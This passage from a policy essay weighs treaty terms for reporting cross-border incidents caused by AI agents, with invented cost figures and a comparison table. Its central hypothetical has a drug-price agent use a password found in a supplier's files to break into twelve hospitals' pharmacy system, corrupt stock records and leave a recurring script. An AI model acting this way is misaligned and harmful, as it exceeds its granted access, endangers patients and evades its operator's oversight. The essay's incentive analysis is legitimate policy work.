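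On secrecy, Gomez and colleagues defer to existing exclusions, and their test discarded the military targeting incident. A treaty with the same gap would tempt governments to call any embarrassing incident a military one. The treaty could instead let a government withhold the model's name, owner and purpose, but require it to disclose which systems were affected and how to stop the damage. Other members would have no good way to check compliance. If an intelligence service had deliberately used the agent to break into systems, its government would say nothing, whatever the treaty required.

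### A developer, two states and twelve hospitals

Suppose a developer in state A sets an agent to compare drug prices. The agent finds a password in a supplier's files and uses it to enter a pharmacy system shared by twelve hospitals in state B. It makes mistaken corrections to their stock records and leaves behind a script that repeats the changes every night. Wards run out of drugs that the system lists as in stock, and the hospitals blame a software update. On Tuesday morning, an engineer at the developer reads the agent's logs and discovers the break-in.

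All the figures here are invented. State B would fine the company $40 million. Lawsuits would cost it $40 million and lost customers another $20 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance that someone traces the agent. The spill-style column assumes that state A copies the Clean Water Act's current immunity for individuals and changes nothing else.

| | No protection | Spill-style immunity in state A | Full design |
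|---|---|---|---|
| Company's cost if it reports | $100 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| Company's average cost if it is silent | $30 million | $30 million | $90 million, with a $200 million penalty for concealment |
| Engineer | Prosecutors in A and B may use his notice | Only prosecutors in B may use it | Neither may use it or evidence derived from it |
| Government of A | Can stay silent, and a warning may count against it | Same | B hears from the developer anyway, and A's own notice is not evidence against it |

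Without protection, a company saves an average of $70 million by not reporting an incident. Immunity like that in spill-reporting laws doesn't change this, because it protects the engineer, not the company, and only in his own country. It might still make him more willing to tell his managers about the incident in writing.

Under the full design the company should report, though doing so would save it only $10 million. Neither financial clause would be enough alone. With the smaller fine but no penalty for silence, reporting would cost $80 million and silence $30 million. With the penalty but no reduction in the fine, reporting would cost $100 million and silence $90 million. The ban on using the notice doesn't change the company's costs, since state B can prove its case from the logs, but it matters to the engineer who has to write the notice and to the government that has to confirm it.

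The most serious objection to the design is that the result depends heavily on the chance of discovery, and an agent may leave nothing that its victims can recognize. If the chance of being traced is below about 27 percent, staying silent again costs the company less than reporting. At 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $700 million, but the 3 percent limit caps it at $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Raising the penalty further would help less than making discovery more likely through tamper-proof logs, surprise inspections of those logs and large rewards for employees who come forward. State A would have to carry out the inspections, and it may not be eager to find incidents that embarrass it.

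The direct notice to state B changes the most for A's government. Under a system that ran only between governments, officials in A could spend days discussing how B would react. With direct notice, B already knows about the incident, and A's silence would make an accident look like an attack. It is therefore in A's interest to send its own notice stating that no government body directed the agent. No evidence rule can prevent B from banning the company's products or cancelling a summit in response.

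Patients in B can't show the notice to a court, but they could still recover more if the company reports. If it stays silent, they have a 30 percent chance of learning whom to sue, so claims worth $40 million bring in $12 million on average. If it reports, they know the defendant's name on the first day and could recover the full amount, provided the logs prove their case as well as the notice would. Victims should therefore care most about the clause on access to the logs. A hospital in B would need courts in A to order a local company to hand over the logs, and without that the promise to preserve victims' claims would mean little.

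State B gives up half its fine and the use of one document, and in return its hospitals can stop the script before it runs again on Tuesday night. The United States and China might both accept such terms, since each has developers that could cause the next incident. Most other countries are far more likely to be in B's position, so they would mostly grant leniency to foreign companies. They would have good reason to insist on the logs and on a penalty for silence large enough to make companies send warnings.
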